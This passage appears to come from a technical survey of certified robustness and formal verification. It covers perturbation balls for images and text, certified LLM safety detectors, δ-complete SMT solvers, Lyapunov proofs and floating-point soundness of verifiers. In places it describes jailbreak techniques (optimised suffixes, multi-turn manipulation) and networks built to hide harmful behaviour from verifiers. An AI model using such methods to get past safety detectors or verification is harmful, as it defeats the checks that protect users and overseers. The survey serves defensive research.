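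Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was very small, with three labellers, all from the research team. They put some of the images into an online quiz so that others could check. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives further examples of changes within 8/255 that alter the class people see, using images from the related CIFAR-100 dataset.

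Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Their finding also implies a ceiling on certified accuracy. Roughly 280 test images have a clear picture of something else within 8/255. A classifier that always agreed with people could not be certified on those images, because the right answer changes within that radius. The true number is probably higher, since the attack targeted a network rather than people. But the networks in the previous section have a certified accuracy of about 35% at this radius, so the ceiling is not what limits them.

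### Harmless changes outside the ball

A ball can also exclude changes that don't alter the meaning. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels at the edge of a stroke completely from ink to background. Nobody would read the digit differently, but the change is 1 under the maximum distance, far outside a ball of radius 0.4. Rotation has the same effect.

Making the ball bigger doesn't solve this. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and an edited copy with a pineapple in place of the bird. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is 19. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every pixel by 5% of its range gives a distance of 19.4 (0.05 times the square root of 150,528, the number of colour values in the image). Any ball around the goldfinch picture that includes the slightly brighter version would therefore include the pineapple.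 The ImageNet certificates described earlier go up to a radius of about 3, so they cover neither change.

The shape of the set has to change. The definition of a certificate works for any *perturbation set*, which is any stated collection of inputs on which the answer should stay the same. For example, the set could contain every rotation of an image by up to ten degrees, or every such rotation followed by a small change to each pixel. Such a set matches one kind of harmless change well, but someone has to think of each kind in advance, because a certificate for rotation does not cover changes such as fog.

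### What a ball means for text

Language models process text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly the way pixel values can, and researchers have used several kinds of distance to measure changes to text.

*Edit distance* counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Some certificates allow only substitutions, often from a list of synonyms. Others use *embedding distance*, where a model converts each token into a list of numbers and the ball contains all small changes to those numbers. This resembles the image case, but most points in the ball correspond to no text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates of this kind typically fail to cover edits of any size.

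Edit distance has both of the faults described above. Inserting "not" into the review "I would recommend this place" reverses its meaning with one edit, while "Go here, you won't regret it" means much the same as the original but shares no words with it. The problem is less severe in long texts, where one word seldom determines the overall meaning. Huang and colleagues themselves call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

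Huang and colleagues adapt randomized smoothing by deleting words at random instead of adding noise to pixels. Suppose we delete each word with probability 0.9 and classify what is left, and an attacker has replaced r words. With probability 0.9^r, all the replaced words get deleted, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winning class's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9^r. With two classes and a unanimous vote, the class keeps at least 53% after six replacements, but the guaranteed share falls to 48% after seven, so the certified radius is six. The classifier sees only about a tenth of the words, which is easier to work with if the text is long, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with the length of the text.

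On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods. The median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five extra word replacements, since there are ten million ways to replace a single word.

### How far text certificates are from harmful inputs

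Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to flag harmful requests. They took 50 harmful requests from a standard collection and randomly replaced tokens in up to a million copies of each. For a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions anywhere in the request. For one based on Meta's Llama 3, it was 6.41 substitutions within a padded region that stands in for text an attacker adds.

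These radii depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if its average score over the noisy copies is at least 0.000046, so for a yes-or-no detector, one flagged copy in about 22,000 is enough. A low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to get a harmful request through, but it can cause more false alarms. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts, and they caution that this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

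The certificate also guarantees only that a flagged request stays flagged, and it doesn't cover harmless requests. Chen and colleagues note that a request may stop being harmful after very few edits. If it needs both a harmful action and a target to be harmful, removing those two pieces makes it harmless, so the label people would give it is stable for at most one edit. A detector with a certified radius of two would still flag the harmless version. This is the same failure as with the digits, except that here the detector errs on the side of caution. Chen and colleagues conclude that token distance doesn't fully match the meaning of language.

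Attacks on language models usually go well beyond two tokens, or even six. An optimised suffix, a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request, is usually 20 tokens long. An attacker can also reword the entire request or spread it over a conversation. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) treats attacks over several turns as a distinct threat, and cites work in which psychological manipulation across turns raised success rates by up to 32 percentage points. Its own certificate is for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters change. The new one assumes only that the attack fails with high probability, which is more realistic, but both certificates cover only attacks that character changes disrupt.

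Other recent certificates change what the ball contains:

- *CluCERT* (2025) measures the radius on a filtered version of the prompt that is supposed to keep its core meaning. Earlier certificates based on masking words, it argues, are ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning. The guarantee then depends on how well the filter picks out the meaning.
- *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers random changes to a prompt that are neutral in meaning, both for single examples and across a population. That suits ordinary variation between users, but an attacker doesn't choose wordings at random.
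- *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with tampering in the training data instead of the prompt.

The last of these also explains why certificates for classifiers don't carry over to generated text. Each token a model produces affects all the later ones, and a classifier's certificate would count any change in wording as a failure, even though many wordings may be acceptable. The method therefore certifies that tampering cannot cause particular harmful outputs, from single tokens to phrases and several turns of conversation.

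Even what counts as the same text is an open question. A word can usually be split into tokens in more than one way, and models normally see only the standard split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) finds that language models are vulnerable to non-standard splits. A person sees the same text whichever split is used, so the distance between two splits is zero if we count character edits, but it may be large if we count token edits.

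### The case for norm balls

There are still decent reasons to certify simple balls. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the practice for ℓp distances, which include the Euclidean and maximum distances. They argue that robustness to small changes of this kind is a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. A model that changes its answer when every pixel moves by 2/255 will also fail on any larger set of harmless changes that includes those. They add that there is growing evidence of benefits unrelated to robustness.

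I think this argument is right for small radii and wrong for large ones.

Certified robustness requires a classifier to give every input within the radius the same label. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, a classifier that always agreed with people would fail this supposed minimum requirement on most of the digits that were altered by hand. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it would fail on a few per cent of images, and at 2/255 probably on very few.

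Tramèr and colleagues go further and suggest that aiming for robustness in such balls may be futile as a way to achieve general robustness, because even networks trained at conservative radii became less sensitive to real changes in the digit. But the altered digits in that experiment lay at a distance of 0.3 or more, outside the balls those networks were trained on. The experiment is therefore a reason not to treat a small certificate as evidence about larger changes, but the certificate still holds within its own radius.

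Norm balls are also a good testbed because they are precise enough for proofs and fair comparisons. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness within them a useful benchmark task. Some of the methods have carried over to other kinds of input. The framework that Chen and colleagues use for tokens gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues when the noise is Gaussian, and for a new kind of noise one only has to recompute the probabilities. The radii don't carry over in the same way, because for each new kind of input somebody has to find out from people where the label changes.

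## Solvers that allow a small numerical error

The certificates described so far cover only the network. If the network controls a machine, a proof must also cover the machine's equations of motion, which often contain functions such as sine. For example, the pull of gravity on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle. No algorithm can answer every question about such equations exactly, so engineers use solvers that allow a small numerical error, δ. How this error affects the guarantee depends on the question they ask.

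### Why exact solving fails

The solvers discussed here are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which take a formula with unknowns and determine whether any values of the unknowns make it true. To prove that a system is safe, an engineer writes a formula that describes a violation and uses the solver to show that it has no solution.

Exact algorithms exist for formulas made of polynomials, although their running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Adding sine makes the problem undecidable, so no algorithm gets every formula right. A formula with sine can require its unknowns to be whole numbers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. It can therefore express any polynomial equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can tell in general whether such an equation has a solution.

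Restricting each unknown to a bounded range blocks this trick but leaves another obstacle. A computer can calculate a value to any number of digits, but even if the first million are all zero, the value may not be exactly zero. A solver that has to distinguish a curve that touches zero from one that barely misses it may therefore never finish.

Before 2012, people who wanted reliable answers from numerical solvers either replaced floating-point arithmetic with exact arithmetic or checked the results afterwards. Gao and colleagues point out that both options lose much of the power of numerical methods. Their example is Flyspeck, a project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture. Validating the numerical part was the hardest piece of the computation and was still unfinished when they wrote.

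### The δ-weakening

Gao and colleagues instead relax the question to allow a small numerical error. They first rewrite the formula so that every condition is an equation f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new nonnegative unknown. The *δ-weakening* of the formula replaces each f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ. A *δ-complete* solver always finishes and returns one of the two answers from the braking example, either unsat (the original formula has no solution) or δ-sat (the weakened formula has one).

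At least one of these is always true, because any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one. Both are true if the original has no solution but the weakened formula does, and in that case the solver may return either.

This overlap makes the problem solvable because the solver never has to determine whether a number is exactly zero. For a single equation, the proof uses a grid over the range of the unknowns, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. The solver computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is within δ/2 of zero, the true value is within 5δ/8 of zero, so δ-sat is correct. Otherwise, f is at least 3δ/8 away from zero at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 away everywhere, so unsat is correct.

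As long as the unknowns are bounded, the argument covers any function that a computer can approximate to any desired accuracy, including the solutions of many differential equations. With sine and exponentials, the problem is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks.

### Branch and prune

A grid that fine would usually have far too many points. dReal, an open-source solver that Gao, Kong and Clarke presented in 2013, uses a method called branch and prune, which resembles the branch and bound of neural network verifiers. For an equation f(x) = 0 it works as follows:

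1. Start a list with one box, which contains the full range of every unknown.
2. Take a box from the list and *prune* it, using interval arithmetic to cut away parts where f can't be zero.
3. If nothing is left of the box, discard it.
4. If the computed range of f over the remaining box is wider than δ, *branch*: split the box in two and put both halves on the list.
5. If the range is no wider than δ, stop and return δ-sat.
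6. When the list is empty, return unsat.

Suppose the equation is x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is above 2, then y² is above 4 and can't equal x, so one pruning step cuts the range of y to between 0 and 2.

Gao and colleagues prove that the method is δ-complete if and only if pruning never enlarges a box, never removes a true solution, and never keeps a box where the computed range of f excludes zero. The second and third conditions make the unsat and δ-sat answers reliable, respectively.

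The equation x² + 0.001 = 0 has no solution on [−1, 1], because the left side is never below 0.001. With δ = 0.01, the weakened formula is true for every x within about 0.095 of zero, so the solver may return either answer. With δ = 0.0001, even the weakened formula has no solution, so the solver must return unsat.

The answer at δ = 0.01 can depend on where the solver splits the range. Suppose it computes x² as x times x, without using the fact that the factors are equal, and splits at −0.05 and 0.05. It discards the two outer boxes because x² is at least 0.0025 there. For the middle box, interval arithmetic puts the product between −0.0025 and 0.0025, and so x² + 0.001 between −0.0015 and 0.0035. This range contains zero and is only 0.005 wide, so the solver returns δ-sat. At δ = 0.0001, it has to split the middle box. If it splits at zero, the range on both halves starts at 0.001, so it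 discards both and returns unsat. If it had split at zero first, it would have returned unsat for either value of δ.

### Looking for a failure or for a design

When the formula describes a violation, as in the braking example, the slack can cause false alarms. An unsat answer is still an exact proof of safety, however large δ is, provided that rounding faults don't corrupt the solver's own arithmetic. Gao and colleagues use this to check whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps, and whether a proposed invariant (a condition that should always stay true) holds.

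*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent data on false alarms. Its system uses a language model to propose proofs of stability and safety. It checks most of the conditions with SMT solvers and sends the rest directly to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts only exact proofs. If a solver returns δ-sat, the system treats the answer as inconclusive and sends that condition to Lean too. The 81 proposals that the system verified involved 296 conditions. The solvers returned δ-sat for eight of these, and Lean then proved all eight, so those δ-sat answers were false alarms. Because the sample contains only proposals that were eventually verified, it doesn't show how often a δ-sat answer is a false alarm in general.

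The error goes in the opposite direction when an engineer asks the solver to find a design. The formula then has the form "there are settings of the controller such that, for every state, the requirement holds". Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extended dReal to such formulas. The useful answer is now δ-sat, because it comes with a design, but the solver has only shown that the design meets the weakened requirement, f ≥ −δ instead of f ≥ 0. With δ = 0.01, an engineer who asks for a braking controller may get one that stops a centimetre too close at every speed.

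The remedy is to use a stronger condition than the one needed. If the formula requires f ≥ δ, the weakened version still guarantees f ≥ 0.

Kong and colleagues faced the same problem inside their algorithm, which rules out settings by searching for states that break the requirement. That search also has a slack, so it can return a state that only seems to break the requirement, which is not a valid reason to rule out a setting. They therefore search for violations of at least 0.99δ with a slack of 0.98δ. Any state found then breaks the requirement by at least 0.01δ. If the search finds none, the design falls short by at most 0.99δ, which is within the permitted δ.

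### The argument that fragile systems are not safe

Gao and colleagues defend the false alarms by arguing that a system which becomes unsafe under a perturbation of at most δ "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". The user should set δ based on the errors the system is meant to tolerate.

The argument depends on δ resembling real disturbances in size and kind. A perturbation adds a constant of at most δ to every equation, whatever its units, so a slack of 0.01 is a centimetre for an equation in metres and more than half a degree for one in radians. Some equations hold exactly under any physical disturbance. If a formula uses the unknowns s and c for the sine and cosine of an angle, the weakened formula allows s² + c² to differ from 1, which is impossible. A δ-sat answer that depends on this is no guide to how fragile the machine is. Real disturbances, such as a sensor delay, may also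 have effects quite unlike those of a small constant error.

It also matters how the engineer wrote the equations. Multiplying both sides of an equation by 100 doesn't change its solutions, but it changes what δ means:

| Equation on [−1, 1] | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x² + 0.001 = 0 | Either answer | unsat |
| 100x² + 0.1 = 0 | unsat | unsat |
| 0.01x² + 0.00001 = 0 | Either answer | Either answer |

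In the braking example, δ = 0.01 is a centimetre if distance is in metres and ten metres if it is in kilometres. A value of δ therefore means little without the equations and units it applies to.

The argument doesn't work in reverse either. An unsat answer doesn't show that a system would stay safe under perturbations of size δ, because the solver may return unsat when both answers are true. So some of the fragile systems that, by the argument, hardly count as safe still pass the check. An engineer who wants a safety margin has to put it in the formula, for example by searching for a speed at which the car stops less than a centimetre outside the minimum gap. If the answer is unsat, the margin is at least a centimetre at every speed.

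Gao and colleagues make an exception for mathematical theorems, since a theorem is either true or false regardless of robustness. They suggest running the solver on the theorem's negation and reducing δ until the solver returns unsat. This works if the theorem holds by some margin. If it holds with no margin, as x² ≥ 0 does at x = 0, the weakened negation has a solution for every δ, so reducing δ may never help. This difficulty arises in proofs that a controller is stable.

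### Lyapunov functions

Many controllers have to bring a machine to a target state and keep it there, such as a pendulum upright or a car in the middle of its lane. Engineers can prove that a controller does this, without calculating the machine's path, with a *Lyapunov function* V. It assigns a number to every state, rather like an energy. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the machine can take. If these conditions hold throughout some domain, the machine approaches the target from any starting point in a region V ≤ c that lies inside the domain, called a region of attraction.

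Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to serve as V, together with a controller. After each round of training, they used dReal to search for states where V was not positive or did not fall, and added any it found to the training data. Training ended when dReal returned unsat. False alarms do little harm here because they only add training points.

V stops falling at the target, so the conditions hold there with no margin. For example, suppose a machine has one state variable x, which moves towards its target of zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero. If V = x², its rate of change is −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target. A violation would be a state other than the target where −2x² ≥ 0, and none exists. But the weakened formula requires only −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds for every state within √(δ/2) of the target. For δ =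 0.001, this distance is about 0.022. Making δ a hundred times smaller makes the distance only ten times smaller, and it stays above zero for any positive δ. *LyZNet* (2024), which describes a tool for learning and verifying Lyapunov functions, reports that dReal returns a counterexample close to the target for a similar inequality.

Most verifiers handle this by either excluding a small region around the target from the check or permitting small violations near it. In the example, excluding all states within r of the target leaves only states where V falls at a rate of at least 2r². The solver must then return unsat for any δ below 2r², which is 0.02 when r = 0.1.

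### Leaving out the centre

Chang and colleagues justify the excluded region by calling disturbances of that size "physically insignificant". *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) describes the exclusion as common practice, and notes that dReal requires it but another solver, Z3, does not. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (January 2026) still leaves out a ball around the target to avoid numerical problems such as underflow.

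Changing the verifier doesn't by itself remove the need to exclude a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, replaced dReal with α,β-CROWN and made verification 40 to 10,000 times faster. They still exclude a region because nothing guarantees that their trained V is exactly zero at the target. They consider the resulting guarantee enough for most practical needs if the region is small.

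Whether the region is insignificant depends on its size and on the task. Kong and colleagues searched for Lyapunov functions for several systems, including a pendulum. Their formula covers states at a distance between 0.1 and 1 from the target. The pendulum's angle is one of its two state variables, so the excluded region around the target includes angles of almost six degrees.

The same experiments show how easily an engineer can focus on the wrong tolerance. Kong and colleagues used δ = 0.05 and multiplied the conditions by 50. For the pendulum, they required a margin of 0.5, so at least 0.45 remained after subtracting δ. For the second system, which behaves like a damped spring with stiffness 2 + sin t at time t, they required no margin, so the solver's answer allowed small violations.

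Direct calculation shows that the function it found meets the exact conditions, despite the slack in the equations, at all times the formula covers, which are those between 0.1 and 1. But the spring is stiffest outside that range, at about t = 1.57. At that moment V rises in some states, such as (0.4, −0.8), so the function doesn't prove that the system is stable at all times.

A check that excludes a region around the target can also succeed when the system never settles at the target. Suppose the target is x = 0, x changes at the rate x(0.0001 − x²), and again V = x². V falls whenever x is more than 0.01 from zero, so a check that excludes everything within 0.1 finds no violation. But closer to zero than 0.01, the state moves away from the target and settles at 0.01 or −0.01. That would be fine for a drone hovering a centimetre too high, but perhaps not for a valve that has to close completely.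 *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) accordingly says that its check, which excludes a small neighbourhood, does not establish asymptotic stability, which requires convergence to the target itself.

The machine may not even stay inside the excluded ball. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the excluded ball has radius 0.1. V can be as high as 1 inside the ball, so the conditions outside it guarantee only that the machine stays where V ≤ 1. That region extends to x₁ = 1, ten times the radius of the ball. Li and colleagues avoid this by excluding a region of the form V ≤ c instead of a ball. V decreases over time at the edge of such a region, so a machine that has entered it can't leave.

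### What still follows

Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, worked out what an incomplete check proves for systems that move in separate steps. Suppose the check leaves out a box extending a distance r from the target in every direction, and that outside the box V is positive and every step lowers it by at least a fixed amount ζ. If the system starts in a region V ≤ ρ from which no step leads out of the checked domain, it must reach the box within roughly V₀/ζ steps, where V₀ is the starting value of V, because V would otherwise become negative.

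After that the machine may leave the box, but it always returns, and V never rises above C·r. The constant C comes from the Lipschitz constants of V, the controller and the machine's dynamics. If these are 10, 5 and 2, and the controller's output at the target is exactly right, C is 100. If r is 0.001, the bound on V is then 0.1, and the shape of V determines how far from the target the machine can get. Lipschitz constants for neural networks are often overestimates, so V may stay well below the proved bound.

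The theorem requires that C·r be below ρ and that the controller's output at the target be close to the output that holds the machine still. If the correct output is zero, Wu and colleagues can ensure the second condition by building the network without bias terms.

Wu and colleagues also show that the machine ends up as close to the target as we like if r is small enough. But the engineer has to run the check at that small r, and a successful check at a larger r isn't evidence that this one will succeed. For a system like the one that comes to rest at 0.01, a check with r = 0.1 succeeds and every check with r below 0.01 fails.

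### Proving the inner region separately

Some methods close the gap with a different proof near the target. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) deals with systems that are exactly linear near the target. A linear system that moves in steps converges if and only if every eigenvalue of its matrix has magnitude below 1, which is easy to check. The method therefore places the excluded box inside the linear region. The Lyapunov function proves that the system reaches the box, and the eigenvalues prove that it then converges to the target.

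Most machines are only approximately linear near the target. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) handles these by restating the condition so that it has a margin. Suppose the target is x = 0, x changes at the rate −x + x³, and V = x². V then changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²), which dReal can't confirm to be negative near the target. But dReal can easily confirm that 1 − x² is positive there, because it equals 1 at the target. Since −2x² is negative everywhere except at the target, V must decrease at every other point nearby.

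In several dimensions, Liu and colleagues separate the dynamics into a linear part and a remainder. They use the mean value theorem to bound the remainder through its derivative, which is zero at the target and must stay below a fixed positive number. For the rest of the domain, they train a neural network as V. dReal checks that V falls at or above a fixed minimum rate between two levels, and that the region below the lower level lies inside the part already proved.

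On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test problem with two state variables, their best network gave a proved region covering 96.31% of the true region of attraction. Verification took almost seven hours, although the network had only 261 parameters. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also splits the proof in two. It constructs V so that a calculation gives a neighbourhood in which V must decrease, and the verifier checks the remaining states.

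The method of Liu and colleagues requires the linear part to be stable. If x changes at the rate −x³, the machine approaches zero, but the linear part is zero and so can't be used to prove it. In August, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) removed this restriction for a broad class of systems. V is now the product of a fixed function suited to the leading terms, such as the cubic one here, and a neural correction that equals 1 at the target. V therefore decreases at points close enough to the target, whatever the network's weights are. An explicit bound gives a distance within which this holds, and a verifier checks the rest.

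For a two-variable system with cubic leading terms, the check took 346 seconds with dReal and 53 seconds with α,β-CROWN. For a ten-variable system, Liu instead tested about a million random states and found no violations among those in the region. He describes this result as numerical evidence, not a certificate.

Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on the systems that each could handle, 51 in total. Under the methods' own conditions, which can include an excluded region or a δ-sat tolerance, they verified 19 systems. Only 11 of those passed when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions everywhere. Of the other eight, four ended in δ-sat and four failed a stricter recheck of a method based on numerical optimisation. Nobody had proved the exact claim for these eight systems, but they may still be stable.

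*LLM2Cert* verified 40 of the 51 systems exactly, using SMT solvers and Lean together. But exact proofs can take far longer. On systems with functions such as sine, Lean alone verified 34 of 40 proposals, taking more than ten minutes on average for each one it verified. The SMT solvers verified only 18 of the 40, but took about eight seconds when they succeeded.

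## Rounding error in neural network verifiers and deployed networks

An engineer who uses a δ-complete solver chooses δ, but nobody chooses the additional slack that rounding adds to a guarantee. Most proofs about neural networks describe a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network calculates with numbers of limited precision. The two can behave differently, so a property proved for the first may not hold for the second.

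### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, as a limited number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 significant digits and single precision keeps 24. Double precision can store every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that it can store only every second one. The computer therefore has to round 2^53 + 1, and it gets 2^53. Szász and colleagues use this to show that the order of a calculation can change its result:

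- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, worked out from left to right, gives 0, because the first step loses the 1.
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

The precision matters too, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Each unit of a neural network adds up many products, often thousands, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums into parts that it computes in parallel. The order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. On some systems, the order changes from one run to the next.

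Rounding can also break a property that a function has by definition. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in single precision, where raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

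### When contradictory answers both count as correct

In the annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, a tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance. If one tool reports a proof of safety and another reports a counterexample, the organisers check the counterexample. If it is valid, the first tool loses the 150 points, so the scores depend on how a valid counterexample is defined.

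A counterexample's input must lie in a given region, and the network's output for it must be unsafe. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed these constraints by a small fixed amount. Relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network is unsafe if its output is 0 or less, and its lowest output anywhere in the region is 0.00005. One tool correctly proves that the network is safe. Another returns the input with the lowest output, which counts as a violation if the tolerance is 0.0001. The two answers of a δ-complete solver can overlap in the same way, but the label "δ-sat" makes clear that the answer is about the relaxed problem.

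In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers discovered that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so it might be valid on the machine that found it and invalid on the one that checked it. They scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the violation, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes. The official ranking used no tolerance.

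| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For each tool, the drop in safety claims counted as correct exactly matched the rise in wrong answers. So a tolerance of one millionth turned 433 accepted safety claims into errors, although some of those claims may have been true of the original problem. It also made the tools NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

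For 2026 the organisers changed the rule. The input must now meet the input constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed reference environment (a CPU with set versions of three programs: Python 3.12, the ONNX library 1.21.0 and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0) and ignore any output that the tool itself reported. What happens next depends on how well the reference output meets the output constraints:

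| Reference output meets the constraints | Tool that reported the counterexample | Tools that claimed safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly | 10 points | Lose 150 points |
| Only within 10⁻⁴ | 10 points | No penalty |
| Not even within 10⁻⁴ | Loses 150 points | No penalty |

The middle category exists because a genuine counterexample close to the boundary can land just inside the safe side when different software evaluates the network. Two tools can still get full points for contradictory answers, but a result just inside the safe side no longer counts as evidence against a proof.

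Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and concede that it leaves the basic problem unsolved. The reference environment also rounds, so its output can differ from the real-number output that most verifiers reason about. A counterexample very close to the boundary may change category depending on how the output is calculated. Fixing the environment makes the verdict reproducible but still dependent on that environment. Like δ, the 10⁻⁴ tolerance depends on scale, so multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 can push a near miss outside it.

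### Correct proofs about the wrong network

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its "safe" verdicts are true of the real-number network, and *practically sound* if they are true of the network as it runs in its deployment environment. Many verifiers handle their own rounding carefully, but only to get the right answer about the real-number network. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't ensure practical soundness either, unless the deployed network also used exact arithmetic.

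To test this, Szász and colleagues made versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that work normally in some environments and fail in others. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in single precision and 0.11% in double precision. Another was sensitive to the order of operations. In PyTorch on a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

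They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images for a network that misbehaves in some environment.

| Network sensitive to | Configurations that failed |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of operations, easiest to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of operations, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of operations, hardest | 10 of 10 |

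The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should still reject it, because nobody can easily list the orders of operations that a complex system might use. That is reasonable for a guarantee against an attacker, but this row is weaker evidence of practical danger than the first row.

These networks were also built to hide harmful behaviour from a verifier. The experiment shows that somebody who controls a network's weights and knows where it will run can do this. It doesn't measure how often rounding invalidates the certificates of ordinary networks.

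In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used a formally verified certifier that relies on Lipschitz bounds and computes in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers running in single precision, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found none, though it could have missed some. In half precision (16 bits), he found false certificates at radii of up to 0.009, so rounding is more of a concern for models that run at low precision.

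Murray also altered the models' weights to amplify rounding errors, which reduced their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same attack then refuted certificates at the usual radii: 24 for handwritten digits (0.25% of those issued), 204 for images of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The certifier cannot distinguish these models from the normal ones because they are almost the same in real arithmetic. Rounding is therefore probably a minor worry at ordinary radii for a single-precision model from a trusted source, but a real-number certificate is not enough for a model from a supplier who might be hostile.

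### Planted counterexamples

Some false certificates come from bugs unrelated to rounding. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, a type of image model, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch such errors by giving verifiers problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept as counterexamples only the 206 inputs that strong attacks failed to find.

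Three verifiers wrongly reported some of these problems as safe. In its standard mode, α,β-CROWN did so for ten problems, and so did NeuralSAT. Both relied on a shared software library that mishandled average pooling layers with unusual settings. The developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou returned 29 false safety results. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

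Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence when they use the same code, such as the shared library. Passing the benchmark is also limited evidence of soundness, because a tool that runs out of time makes no false claim. PyRAT, for example, made no false claims but also found none of the planted counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require a checkable proof with every claim of safety. This stronger remedy would expose bugs like these, but a proof about real numbers would still not account for rounding in the deployed network.

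### Certificates that allow for rounding

The simplest fix in principle is for the verifier to use the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then practically sound, but this requires that the order never change in deployment. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would need to find the one that gives the lowest result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as an alternative to floating point.

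Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding to the certificate. The ordinary Lipschitz check requires

margin > L · ε,

where the margin is the gap between the top score and another class's score, and L limits how fast that gap can change. No value of L works for the floating-point network, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount even if two inputs are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the L of the real-number network and requires

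margin > L · ε + E.

E is an upper bound on the damage from rounding, both at the certified input and at any other input in the perturbation ball. A bigger E means fewer certificates at a given radius. To reduce E, a developer can run the model in double precision as well before deployment and measure how far the results differ. The table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision:

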